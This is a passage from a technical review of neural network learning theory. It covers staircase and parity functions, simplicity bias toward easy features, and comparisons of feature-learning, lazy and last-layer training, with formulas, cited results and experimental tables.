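In both cases the step finds only z1. The readout can then fit a different linear function of the other inputs for each value of z1. It can therefore learn z1z2, which is linear in z2 once z1 is known, but not z2z3, which is still a product of two unknown directions. Both terms have degree 2, so degree alone does not predict the difference.

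In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified model of the network after this step. The formula closely matched the original network's errors. After the step, the network could learn nonlinear functions along the direction of the gradient.

A single step can find several directions at once if it uses more data. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that about d² examples are enough for certain polynomials with no linear part. Dandi and colleagues proved that one step needs at least that many, and that some directions need a higher power of d, which the leap determines.

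Taking more steps is usually a better use of data. With a fresh batch of about d examples at each step, the network can learn a new direction every time, as long as the target has a term that is linear in the new direction once the earlier ones are known. At that batch size, no fixed number of steps is enough to learn a direction without such a term.

### Building features on top of features

In a two-layer network, the hidden units learn which variables matter, and the readout combines the hidden units' outputs to fit the target. Deeper networks can also compute a simple feature in one layer and use it as an input to the next.

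The 2021 staircase paper proves that this works for a network whose units square their weighted sums. If u and v are each +1 or −1, then (u + v)²/2 − 1 = uv, so one unit can multiply two earlier outputs. Training proceeds one unit at a time. Some unit learns to output x1, a later unit that receives x1 and x2 learns x1x2, and another multiplies that by x3. A unit stays at zero if the product it could form would not reduce the error.

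The network in this proof has sparse random connections, so each unit receives at most two useful inputs. The training time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent in the explicit bound is 172,368. The theorem therefore shows that this way of learning is possible, but doesn't give a useful estimate of how long it takes in practice.

Simple features can also be functions of many variables. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in all d inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. The target can have degree kq, so a kernel needs about d^(kq) examples. For a large class of such targets, a three-layer network needs only about d^k. With 100 inputs, k = 2 and q = 3, the network needs about 10,000 examples and the kernel about a trillion.

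The network first fits the low-degree part of the target, which is nearly proportional to p. It then learns g as a function of that single number. In both stages, training adjusts only the weights that combine fixed random units, so this amounts to two rounds of last-layer training, one on top of the other. The random units can therefore stay frozen, as long as the network can learn an intermediate feature and apply new nonlinear units to it. The result requires Gaussian inputs and a p made up of many separate pieces.

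### Parity

The parity of a set of bits is their product, a complex term with no simpler terms for a network to learn first. A fixed kernel needs about d^k examples to learn a parity of k bits. Training the whole network can succeed when k is small, but it takes a long time.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews the experiments on this. Barak and colleagues (2022) found that standard networks learn parities of k input bits in a number of steps that grows as a power of the total number of inputs, and the exponent increases with k. The loss stays flat for most of that time and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the signal from the relevant bits gradually strengthens without affecting the loss. Merrill and colleagues (2023) traced the sudden drop to rapid growth in the weights of a few units.

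Changing the input distribution can remove the wait by turning the parity into a staircase. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that its average is 1/2, and write xi = ui + 1/2. Then

x1x2x3 = u1u2u3 + (u1u2 + u1u3 + u2u3)/2 + (u1 + u2 + u3)/4 + 1/8

Each variable now has its own linear term, which gives gradient descent a signal from the start. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* also relies on a changed input distribution. But biased bits do not help by themselves. When Abbe and colleagues used biased bits but made the target a product of the centred variables ui, which has no lower-degree terms, their network failed again.

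Long parities are much harder to learn, even though a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only k + 1 units to compute a parity of k bits, because the answer depends only on their sum. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that gradient descent with added random noise fails on such networks unless the width or the number of steps is exponentially large in k. Their theorem applies to each long parity individually, including the product of all the inputs, whereas older results showed only that every algorithm of this kind fails on some parity.

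A hidden ReLU unit turns on for some inputs and stays off for the rest, and its gradient depends on how well this split correlates with the parity. The proof shows that, for random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The gradient is so small for nearly all weights that the added noise moves the weights at random.

The theorem measures success by the correlation between the output and the parity, not by squared error. Its constants are also so large that, with 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units, 1,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to parities of at least about 1,700 bits. In practice networks fail on much shorter parities, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting where the failures begin.

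The result also depends on the initial weights. If a unit has equal weights on the relevant bits and zero elsewhere, its correlation with the parity shrinks only as a power of k. Abbe and colleagues note that a network can learn the product of all the inputs efficiently when its initial weights are random signs, but that this guarantee does not hold for Gaussian weights.

Training can be difficult even without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers parity in a tree-shaped model that multiplies small arrays of numbers. Its theorem rules out a class of spurious local minima, so a downhill path exists. But with n input bits, there is a partly trained state from which every downhill path has order at least n/2, so the error hardly changes at first.

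More data does not always help either. Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on parities of half the input bits. With a fixed number of steps, the fully connected networks improved steadily as the training set grew, but the transformers sometimes got worse. In one comparison, a wider transformer with 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps did worse than a narrower one with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. Accuracy was also low on the training set, so the larger dataset had slowed learning rather than caused overfitting.

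When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, larger datasets let the transformers learn longer parities, though they still progressed more slowly on the parities they learned only partly. The comparison between architectures is less certain because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks at the same width setting and used a different learning rate.

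### When the simple clue is in the inputs

In the examples so far, the simple terms are part of the target, but they can also come from correlations within the inputs. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, studied networks that had to distinguish pure noise from inputs with hidden patterns. One was unusually high variance along a direction u. Another was a non-Gaussian pattern along a direction v that did not affect the variance, so a network could detect it only from relationships among four input coordinates at a time. Complexity here means the number of coordinates in such a relationship.

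For a single neuron that sees each example once, finding u alone takes slightly more than d examples, while finding v alone takes about d³. Having both patterns in the data does not help if their strengths vary independently across inputs. If the strengths are positively correlated, the neuron can find both directions with about d log²d examples.

This happens because the correlation makes the pull towards v proportional to the neuron's current alignment with u. Without the correlation, the pull is proportional to the cube of the neuron's alignment with v. With 128 inputs, a random neuron starts with an alignment of about 0.09, and the cube of that is about 0.0007. The effect depends on the two patterns tending to be strong in the same inputs, so making the directions u and v overlap does not produce it.

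Bardone and Goldt saw a similar speed-up in a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units. It began to use the non-Gaussian pattern after about 10,000 steps when the strengths were correlated, compared with about a million when they were independent. The long plateau also disappeared. The same kind of network showed no plateau when trained on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with natural images containing such correlations but doesn't prove that they do.

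### Telling same from different

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) tested whether a network learns the relationship "same" or only memorizes examples. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to say whether two random vectors, each with d numbers, were identical. All the training pairs came from a fixed set of L vectors, or symbols. The test pairs used new ones, so memorizing the training symbols didn't help.

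Four hidden units are enough to solve most cases. Let A and B be the sums of the numbers in the two vectors. With suitable weights, the units compute

|A + B| − r|A − B|

for some positive number r. If the vectors are identical, the second part is zero and the result is positive. If they are different, the result is negative with probability (2/π) arctan r, which is about 94% for r = 10 and approaches 100% as r grows.

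Networks in the feature-learning regime learned a solution of this kind. Units that pushed the output toward "same" had matching weights for the two vectors, and units that pushed it toward "different" had opposite weights. These networks needed few training symbols, and the number hardly depended on d. Tong and Pehlevan made the same network lazier by changing its output scale and learning rate. The lazy networks needed many more symbols, and the number rose with d. Their theory gives an upper bound of order d² on the number of symbols a lazy network needs. Results on image versions of the task followed the same pattern.

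This task is fairly simple when measured by degree. The dot product of the two vectors has degree 2, and when d is large, it is close to 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for different ones. A fixed kernel also needs d² examples to learn a general function of degree 2, although Tong and Pehlevan counted symbols instead of pairs. Their experiment shows that letting the hidden weights move can greatly reduce the data needed, even for a feature of low degree. It does not measure how many symbols last-layer training would need, because the lazy networks still trained every layer.

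## When full training relies more heavily on the simplest feature

On a staircase function, learning a simple term helps a fully trained network find the complex ones, and some error remains until it has learned them all. But when one simple feature of the data predicts the answer, learning that feature leaves little error to drive further learning, and the network may never learn the complex features. In some of these cases, a fully trained network relies on the simplest feature even more heavily than one with only its last layer trained.

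### Strong features pull ahead

This is easiest to see in a linear network, whose hidden units output their weighted sums unchanged. Suppose the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, each with variance 1) and the target is 3x1 + x2. Both terms have degree 1, so they are equally simple by that measure and differ only in strength.

For last-layer training, let each frozen hidden unit pass on one input unchanged. The readout weight w for a term of strength s then changes at the rate s − w. Starting from zero, it follows

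w = s(1 − e^(−t))

Both weights reach half their final value at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. The stronger term's weight changes faster but has further to go, so the network learns both terms at the same relative speed.

In full training, each term passes through two weights, a into the hidden unit and b out of it, and its coefficient is w = ab. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − w) and b at the rate a(s − w), so

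rate of change of w = (a² + b²)(s − w)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the right-hand side becomes 2w(s − w). A small coefficient therefore grows like e^(2st), and the stronger term pulls ahead exponentially. From a starting value w0, a term is half-learned at

t = ln(s/w0 − 1) / 2s

For w0 = 0.001, this is 1.33 for the term of strength 3 and 3.45 for the term of strength 1. At t = 2, full training has learned 98% of the strong term and 5% of the weak one, while last-layer training has learned 86% of both.

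The gap comes from the small starting weights. If a instead starts at 10 and b at 0, a² + b² stays close to 100 throughout, and both terms are half-learned at about time 0.007. In this lazy regime, full training learns the two terms as evenly as last-layer training does.

A network that needs both terms eventually learns the weak one. But suppose either input is enough, because x1 = 3y and x2 = y, where the label y is +1 or −1. Last-layer training from zero ends with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so x1 supplies 90% of the output. Full training from 0.001 ends with weights of about 0.331 and 0.007, so x1 supplies 99.3%. In full training, the error disappears while the second weight is still tiny, so that weight stops growing.

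In a nonlinear network, a complex feature usually gives hidden units a weaker signal at the start of training than a simple one does, so it corresponds to the weak input here.

### Experiments with redundant features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs when it uses only that feature. A linear coordinate, with one class on each side of zero, needs one piece. A k-slab coordinate, in which the two classes alternate in k bands, needs k − 1. Ranking features by polynomial degree gives the same order, since a polynomial needs a degree of at least k − 1 to separate k alternating bands.

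Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, then scrambled some of the coordinates by replacing their values with those from other examples. Scrambling all 49 slab coordinates made no difference to the predictions, while scrambling the linear one reduced accuracy to chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one linear coordinate and 249 slab coordinates.

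Without the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples, so they had enough capacity and data. A nonlinear feature can also keep networks from using the others. When the simplest coordinate was a five-slab and the rest were seven-slabs, the networks used only the five-slab.

Networks trained on images also relied on the simplest feature. In the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars and the other pairs ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on their outputs. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

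This preference can reduce accuracy even on new data like the training set. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with seven-slab coordinates that predicted all of them. Fully connected networks still did not use the slabs and scored about 95% on new examples. The networks fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

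Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden ReLU layer. Their data has one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of noise. After a few large steps, the hidden weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. As in the first step of the staircase calculation, a hidden weight grows early if its input is correlated with the label. The linear coordinate is correlated with the label, but the slab coordinate isn't, because it is zero for one class and equally often +1 and −1 for the other. By the time the network could learn the slab coordinate, it has almost no error left to correct.

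The theorem applies when only the hidden layer is trained and the readout stays fixed, which is the reverse of last-layer training. The experiments varied the architecture, activation, optimizer and regularization, but not which layers were trainable. They show that full training can rely entirely on the simplest feature, but not whether last-layer training would rely on it less.

### Why one separable coordinate is enough

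Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general result that measures complexity by the number of input directions a network uses. Their theorem covers data with these properties:

- Within each class, the coordinates are independent of one another.
- The first coordinate is at least γ in one class and at most −γ in the other, where γ is 1 or more.
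- No other coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold.
- At least one of the others separates them perfectly with a more complicated rule.

The network has one hidden ReLU layer, is infinitely wide and trains in the feature-learning regime. If training converges, it converges to a network that computes a multiple of

ReLU(1 + γx1) − ReLU(1 − γx1)

Every hidden unit has become one of two kinds, and both depend only on the first coordinate. Adding a thousand more predictive coordinates would not change this, as long as none of them is linearly separable.

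The proof uses the fact that training on a classification loss tends towards the largest margin, which here means the output on the worst-classified example relative to the size of the weights. If a coordinate is +1 or −1 in one class and 0 in the other, a unit with a positive weight on it responds more to half of the first class and less to the other half. Covering the whole class therefore takes two kinds of unit. A unit that uses the linear coordinate helps with every example in its class, which makes it a better use of limited weights.

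Shah and colleagues describe the same behaviour as reducing the margin, which they measure as the distance from an example to the decision boundary. A network that used all the features would have a much larger margin, so small changes to the input would be less likely to make it misclassify an example.

### Fixed kernels take the shortcut too

A lazy network can still rely only on the simplest feature. Morwani and colleagues proved this for a narrower dataset, in which x1 is γ times the label and every other coordinate is +1 or −1 in one class and 0 in the other. They studied the largest-margin classifier that the NTK allows for a network in the lazy regime with both layers trained. With enough coordinates, the class it predicts depends only on x1.

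The feature-learning theorem establishes more than the lazy theorem. It covers a broad family of distributions and shows that the output does not depend on the other coordinates. The lazy theorem covers one specific distribution and shows only that the predicted class does not depend on them, so they may still affect the prediction's confidence. It also requires γ to be at least 7 but small compared with √d, which makes the linear coordinate larger than each of the others but small compared with all of them together.

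The eigenvalues from earlier sections give a simple example that includes last-layer training. Take 128 random bits and train only on inputs where x1 = x2x3, so that the label equals both. A kernel that fits this data divides its prediction between the two features in proportion to their eigenvalues. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the product x2x3 gets

- 0.5% of the prediction under the CK (last-layer training)
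- 0.7% under the NTK (lazy full training)

Yang and Salman's comparison implies that lazy training gives the complex feature slightly more weight than full training does, but both rely almost entirely on the single bit.

Whether full training relies more heavily on the simple feature than last-layer training does therefore depends on the frozen features. In the linear example, the frozen units treated both inputs alike, so last-layer training split the prediction between them more evenly than full training did. With 128 bits and random ReLU units, the CK already bases nearly all of its prediction on the simpler feature, so full training can't rely on it much more. Full training can even rely on the simpler feature less, as it did for two networks in Abbe and colleagues' experiments with incomplete training data.

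Morwani and colleagues also compared the feature-learning and lazy regimes on real images. They passed each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, which turns it into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with one hidden layer on those numbers. They looked for a few directions in this 2,048-dimensional space that determined the prediction. To check these directions, they replaced everything outside them with values from another image and counted how often the predicted class changed.

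| Dataset | Directions, feature learning | Predictions changed | Directions, lazy | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.4% | 1 | 5.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12.0% | 15 | 11.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 6 | 20.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.4% | 2 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 200 | 18.2% |

(Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds.)

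Networks in both regimes used a small fraction of the available directions, usually fewer with feature learning. The comparison is rough because Morwani and colleagues found the directions differently in each regime. With feature learning, they took the strongest directions of the hidden weights. The lazy network's hidden weights had no small set of dominant directions, so the researchers searched for directions that reproduced the network's predictions.

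The directions the networks ignored were still useful. A new network trained without the chosen directions lost 0.4 to 7.7 percentage points of accuracy in the feature-learning regime and 0.5 to 3.0 points in the lazy regime.

### Data with no linear shortcut

All the theorems so far apply only when a coordinate separates the classes on its own. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) drops this requirement for networks with small initial weights and a slightly smoothed ReLU.

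While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the hidden units don't affect one another. Each unit moves independently to make the following quantity large in absolute value:

G(v) = ½ × average of y × (output of a unit with weights v)

A unit pointing in a direction v of length 1 grows at a rate set by G(v), so units in the best directions grow exponentially faster than the rest. In the same way, the linear network learns the input of strength 3 faster than the input of strength 1. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that when the weights reach a moderate size, the only units that matter are clustered around the directions where the absolute value of G is largest. The number of these directions depends on the data. Making the network wider puts more units in each cluster but doesn't add clusters.

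In one example, one class clusters around the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other around (0, 1) and (0, −1), with small variations in any further coordinates. No straight line separates these classes, but the degree-2 function x1² − x2² does. The hidden units settle on four directions, one for each cluster. In an experiment with 4,096 hidden units, nearly all of them settled on those directions, and the rest had smaller weights. The function the network learns is not linear, so simplicity here means using few directions.

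The result for the end of training relies on an assumption about how a network with only four units behaves, which Tsoy and Konstantinov checked by simulation. Under that assumption, the network ends up using only the four directions and can no longer represent anything else that its random starting weights could.

This suggests that long training might destroy information about complex features. To test this, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit always matched the photograph's class. At intervals, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer, using images whose digits and photographs no longer matched. The classifier never identified more than about 45% of the photographs, compared with about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone.

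The classifier's accuracy rose quickly at first, so training on the shortcut produced some features that were useful for the photographs. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points with a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs had therefore weakened but not disappeared.

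### Blocking the simple feature

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) examines a four-layer fully connected network trained on the two-class MNIST-CIFAR data. Any weight matrix can be split into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. In the first layer, the top two directions detected digits and picked up little signal from the photographs.

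Yunis then trained new networks one after another on the same data, each time preventing every layer from using the top three directions of all the earlier networks. The early networks relied on digits alone. Swapping the digits between the classes raised their error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. The later networks, which had lost the easily readable digit features, began to use the photographs, and swapping the photographs then gave an error above 60%. All the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. The network could therefore use the complex feature, but ordinary training did not require it.

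Blocking directions worked less well on larger image networks. A group of these networks trained this way scored 30.4% on a new task, barely better than the 29.8% for a group trained independently. Yunis suggests that a large network can satisfy the restriction by rearranging the same features among its units.

### The optimizer

Plain gradient descent takes larger steps on weights with larger gradients, which favours whatever feature has the strongest signal at the start. Adam, the most widely used alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a small but consistent gradient can move as fast as one with a large gradient. In the linear example, steps that depend only on the gradient's sign would increase both coefficients equally fast, and the weak term would be half-learned first.

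Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, proved that gradient descent and a simplified form of Adam, which uses only the signs of the gradients, can learn different boundaries from the same data. In their example, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the second and has a bend. Gradient descent on the hidden weights aligns every unit with the first coordinate and produces a straight boundary. Simplified Adam points some units diagonally and produces a bent boundary. In simulations with ordinary Adam, the bent boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

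The difference was larger on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by digit and vehicle. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form that uses a small batch of examples at each step, and 14.2% with Adam. Both networks still relied mostly on the digit, but Adam's had learned more about the photographs, since refitting the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD.

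The same pattern appeared on bits, where a feature's degree measures its complexity. The complex feature, the sign of an eight-term staircase, always gave the correct label. The simple feature was a single bit correlated with the label. A three-layer network reached 97.9% test accuracy with Adam and 89.6% with SGD.

Other optimizers that boost weak signals don't necessarily have this effect. Yunis tried Muon, which gives the weaker directions of each weight matrix a larger share of the update, and the network still didn't use the photographs. Shah and colleagues also found that changing the optimizer did not remove the bias. In both experiments the simple feature predicted every label, so the network had no exceptions from which to learn that the feature was unreliable.

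### The activation function

The activation function matters here, as it did for the kernels. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation using two nested training loops. The inner loop trains a network from scratch with a fixed activation, and the outer loop adjusts the activation to reduce the error on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much the output goes up and down along a straight path between two training examples. This measure is closest to the smoothness measure.

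On standard image classification datasets, the best activations the search found were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended very close to GELU, a smoothed ReLU already in common use. A preference for simple functions seems to suit these tasks well.

When the network instead had to output the class number for the same images, as a regression problem, the learned activations gave clearly better accuracy and more complex functions. On 16 sets of tabular data, they closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees, though the best level of complexity varied between datasets. In tasks with shortcuts, different learned activations led the network to rely on different features of the image. The activation is part of the network whichever layers are trainable, so changing it could also change which features last-layer training tends to learn, but Teney and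 colleagues did not test that.

### The amount of data

If two features both predict every label, more examples of the same kind can't show the network which one to use. Extra data helps only if it includes examples where the simple feature doesn't predict the label.

In the 128-bit example, let the label be x2x3, and suppose x1 now agrees with it 95% of the time, a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data, a kernel first learns to use x1, then gradually replaces it with the correct product because of the 5% of cases where x1 is wrong. The shortcut through x1 slows this down, because once the network uses x1, only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the original signal for x2x3 remains. At the learning rates used earlier, reducing the error on the product to 37% of its starting value takes about 86,000 steps for last-layer training and 29,000 for lazy full training. Without the shortcut, it would take 16,400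 and 5,500.

A shortcut that is right 99% of the time leaves only 4% of the signal, so learning is about 25 times slower. The same loss of signal affects a network in the feature-learning regime once it has fitted the shortcut.

With limited data, a network may never make the switch. A kernel needs roughly 128², or 16,000, examples to learn a general function of degree 2, even without a competing feature, according to Ghorbani and colleagues' result. With fewer, it can use the single bit and memorize the exceptions, much as Shah and colleagues' networks did with their noisy coordinate. A network in the feature-learning regime can learn x2x3 from far fewer examples, so more data should make a difference sooner.

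### Fewer directions but a rougher function

Networks in the feature-learning regime tend to use fewer input directions than lazy ones, which makes them simpler by that measure. But the functions they learn can be less smooth, as Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) showed in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*.

The network has one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, and its inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. With small initial weights, or a small penalty on large ones, feature learning leaves the hidden units pointing in a limited number of directions. However wide the network is, it behaves as if it had about n hidden units, where n is the number of training examples. Its output is a sum of about n functions that each have a sharp kink. A kernel method averages over a continuous spread of units, which smooths out the kinks.

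For a very smooth target, Petrini and colleagues estimated that the squared error on new inputs falls like

- n^(−2 − 6/(d−1)) for last-layer training
- n^(−2 − 2/(d−1)) for lazy full training
- n^(−1 − 3/(d−1)) for feature learning

In ten dimensions, ten times as much data therefore divides the error by about 460, 170 and 22 respectively. If the target is rough enough, the error falls at the same rate for all three. These estimates come from an asymptotic argument, not a proof, but simulations of lazy training and feature learning agreed with them.

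This is some of the best support for the claim that last-layer training is better at simple features, when "simple" means smooth. Feature learning did worse than the NTK even when the target was a constant, which is as simple as a function can be by degree, smoothness or number of directions. Last-layer training also had an advantage on constants in Yang and Salman's experiments, though perhaps for a different reason, since they used fresh data at every step.

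The same problem may explain why fully connected networks often classify images better with lazy training, a result Geiger and colleagues also found. Stretching or bending a picture slightly doesn't change what it shows, so a good classifier's output should hardly change either. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position, and compared the effect on the output with that of random noise of the same size. On all three image datasets, networks in the feature-learning regime were more sensitive to the deformations than lazy ones and made more errors on new images.

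Feature learning helped these networks ignore uninformative pixels near the edges, as expected from using fewer directions, but the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit. In convolutional networks, however, feature learning reduces sensitivity to small deformations, and Petrini and colleagues could not fully explain why.

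## The order of learning on natural images and text

Tasks on photographs and sentences have no agreed polynomial degree. For example, many different polynomials in the pixel values label every photograph in a dataset correctly and differ only on images outside it. Researchers therefore measure substitutes for degree, such as how much of a network's performance a linear classifier accounts for, which statistics of the data the network has learned, or whether the network depends on coarse or fine detail.

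### How much a linear classifier explains

A linear classifier adds up the pixel values with a weight for each and decides by the sign of the total, so it uses only terms of degree 1. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance such a classifier explains as training goes on. Write F for the network's answer, L for the linear classifier's answer and Y for the correct label. Their measure is

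I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the information that the network's answer gives about the label. The second is the information about the label that it adds to the linear classifier's answer. If the second term is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

The experiments used convolutional networks on three two-class image tasks and a fully connected network on an artificial task with 100 inputs. The table shows the share of performance explained when each network first did as well as the linear classifier.

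| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share explained by it | Share explained by a random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| artificial, a line plus a wave | 80% | 74% | 27% |

The random classifier in the last column is as accurate as the linear one, but its errors are random. It explains part of the network's performance only because both are often right, and this overlap grows with accuracy. The MNIST result is therefore the weakest evidence of early linear learning. The gap between the linear and random classifiers is largest for the third task. However, many linear classifiers do equally well on that task, and Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by fitting it to the network's answers, which makes it more likely to explain a high share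 of the network's performance.

As training continued, the part explained by the linear classifier stayed about the same while the networks' accuracy rose. The networks kept what they had learned first and added to it, even after they began to memorize training examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained the ResNet's early progress and then levelled off, starting with the shallowest. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks, perhaps because the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity.

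These results show only that, early in training, a network mostly agrees with a linear function on images like those in the dataset. Its outputs on other inputs can be far from linear.

### Means, then covariances, then higher statistics

Another approach is to examine the statistics of the images in each class. The mean is the average image, and the covariance describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time. The order of a statistic resembles degree, since both are the number of values multiplied together, but order describes the data rather than the function the network computes.

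Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed the difference with a single neuron that separates two classes. Let m be the difference between the class means and C the covariance within the classes. Expanding the gradient in powers of the weights w gives a sequence of solutions:

1. At the lowest order, w points along m, so the neuron uses only the means.
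2. At the next order, w points along C⁻¹m. This gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot.
3. Further terms bring in fourth-order statistics. In their example, these turn w towards the best possible boundary.

In simulations, the neuron's weights moved through these solutions in the same order. Its boundary stayed a straight line, so it used more complex statistics without computing a more complex function. The neuron has no hidden layer, so this order of learning doesn't depend on training one.

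Last-layer training with squared error is more restricted in one respect. Its updates depend only on the means and covariances of the frozen units' outputs, and on their correlations with the label. Higher-order statistics of the images can affect the readout only because the frozen units are nonlinear. (The single neuron got past covariances because its output passes through an S-shaped function.)

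To test deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, then measured accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images. The imitations captured progressively more of the data:

- Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of each class matched training on real images for about 50 steps.
- Images from a set of generative networks, one for each class, matched it for about 1,000 steps.
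- CIFAR-5m, whose images come from a better generative model, matched it for about 2,000 steps.

With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set. Over those steps, a network trained on real photographs classified them no better than one trained on noise with matching means and covariances. The same order appeared in a fully connected network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet also followed this order when every layer was retrained, but it learned faster.

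Equal accuracy is indirect evidence, since two networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they shifted and stretched the images of one class until their mean and covariance matched those of another. A network that relies on these statistics should choose the second class. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 did so for more than 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images. Random guessing would pick the second class 10% of the time, and a network unaffected by the edit should pick it much less often, because it would keep choosing the original class.

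They also generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images that matched only the values of individual pixels than on images that also matched the covariances. Accuracy later fell, often below chance, as the networks came to depend on higher-order statistics. It hardly fell on MNIST, where means and covariances alone are enough to produce recognizable digits. Network size made little difference.

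### Short word sequences before longer ones

In text, the order of a statistic corresponds to the length of a sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read. If we represent each position as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token there, the pair "the dog" is present exactly when the product of two entries is 1, so detecting it takes a feature of degree 2. Belrose and colleagues proved that, in general, the frequencies of sequences of n tokens are statistics of order n.

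They tested this on copies of the Pythia language models saved at many points in training. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated text that matched the training data's frequencies of either single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens, then measured how well each copy predicted it.

The models reached their best early score on the single-token text first and then on the pair text, both between about 64 and 256 training steps. Their predictions then got worse until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict the longer patterns of real text.

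Later, the predictions improved again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a passage to predict the rest. In the largest model, copies saved later in training made better predictions towards the end of each artificial passage, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A model's score on simple text therefore doesn't directly show which statistics it uses, because a more capable model can work out the simple rule as it reads.

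All of these experiments trained every layer of a multi-layer network, except the single-neuron experiment, which had only one layer to train. They show that full training on natural data tends to learn simple features first, but they cannot show whether last-layer training does so more strongly.

### Comparing the two kernels on photographs

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, made a more direct comparison. They computed the exact CK and NTK for infinitely wide ReLU networks and used each to classify CIFAR-10 images. They also trained finite networks with the same architectures, first with a small learning rate and no other aids. One convolutional architecture passes the values at all image positions to the readout, while the other averages them over positions first. The table gives test accuracy.

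| Architecture | CK | NTK | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 58.6% | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| convolutional, all positions | 66.7% | 66.8% | 60.7% |
| convolutional, averaged | 78.0% | 77.0% | 80.6% |

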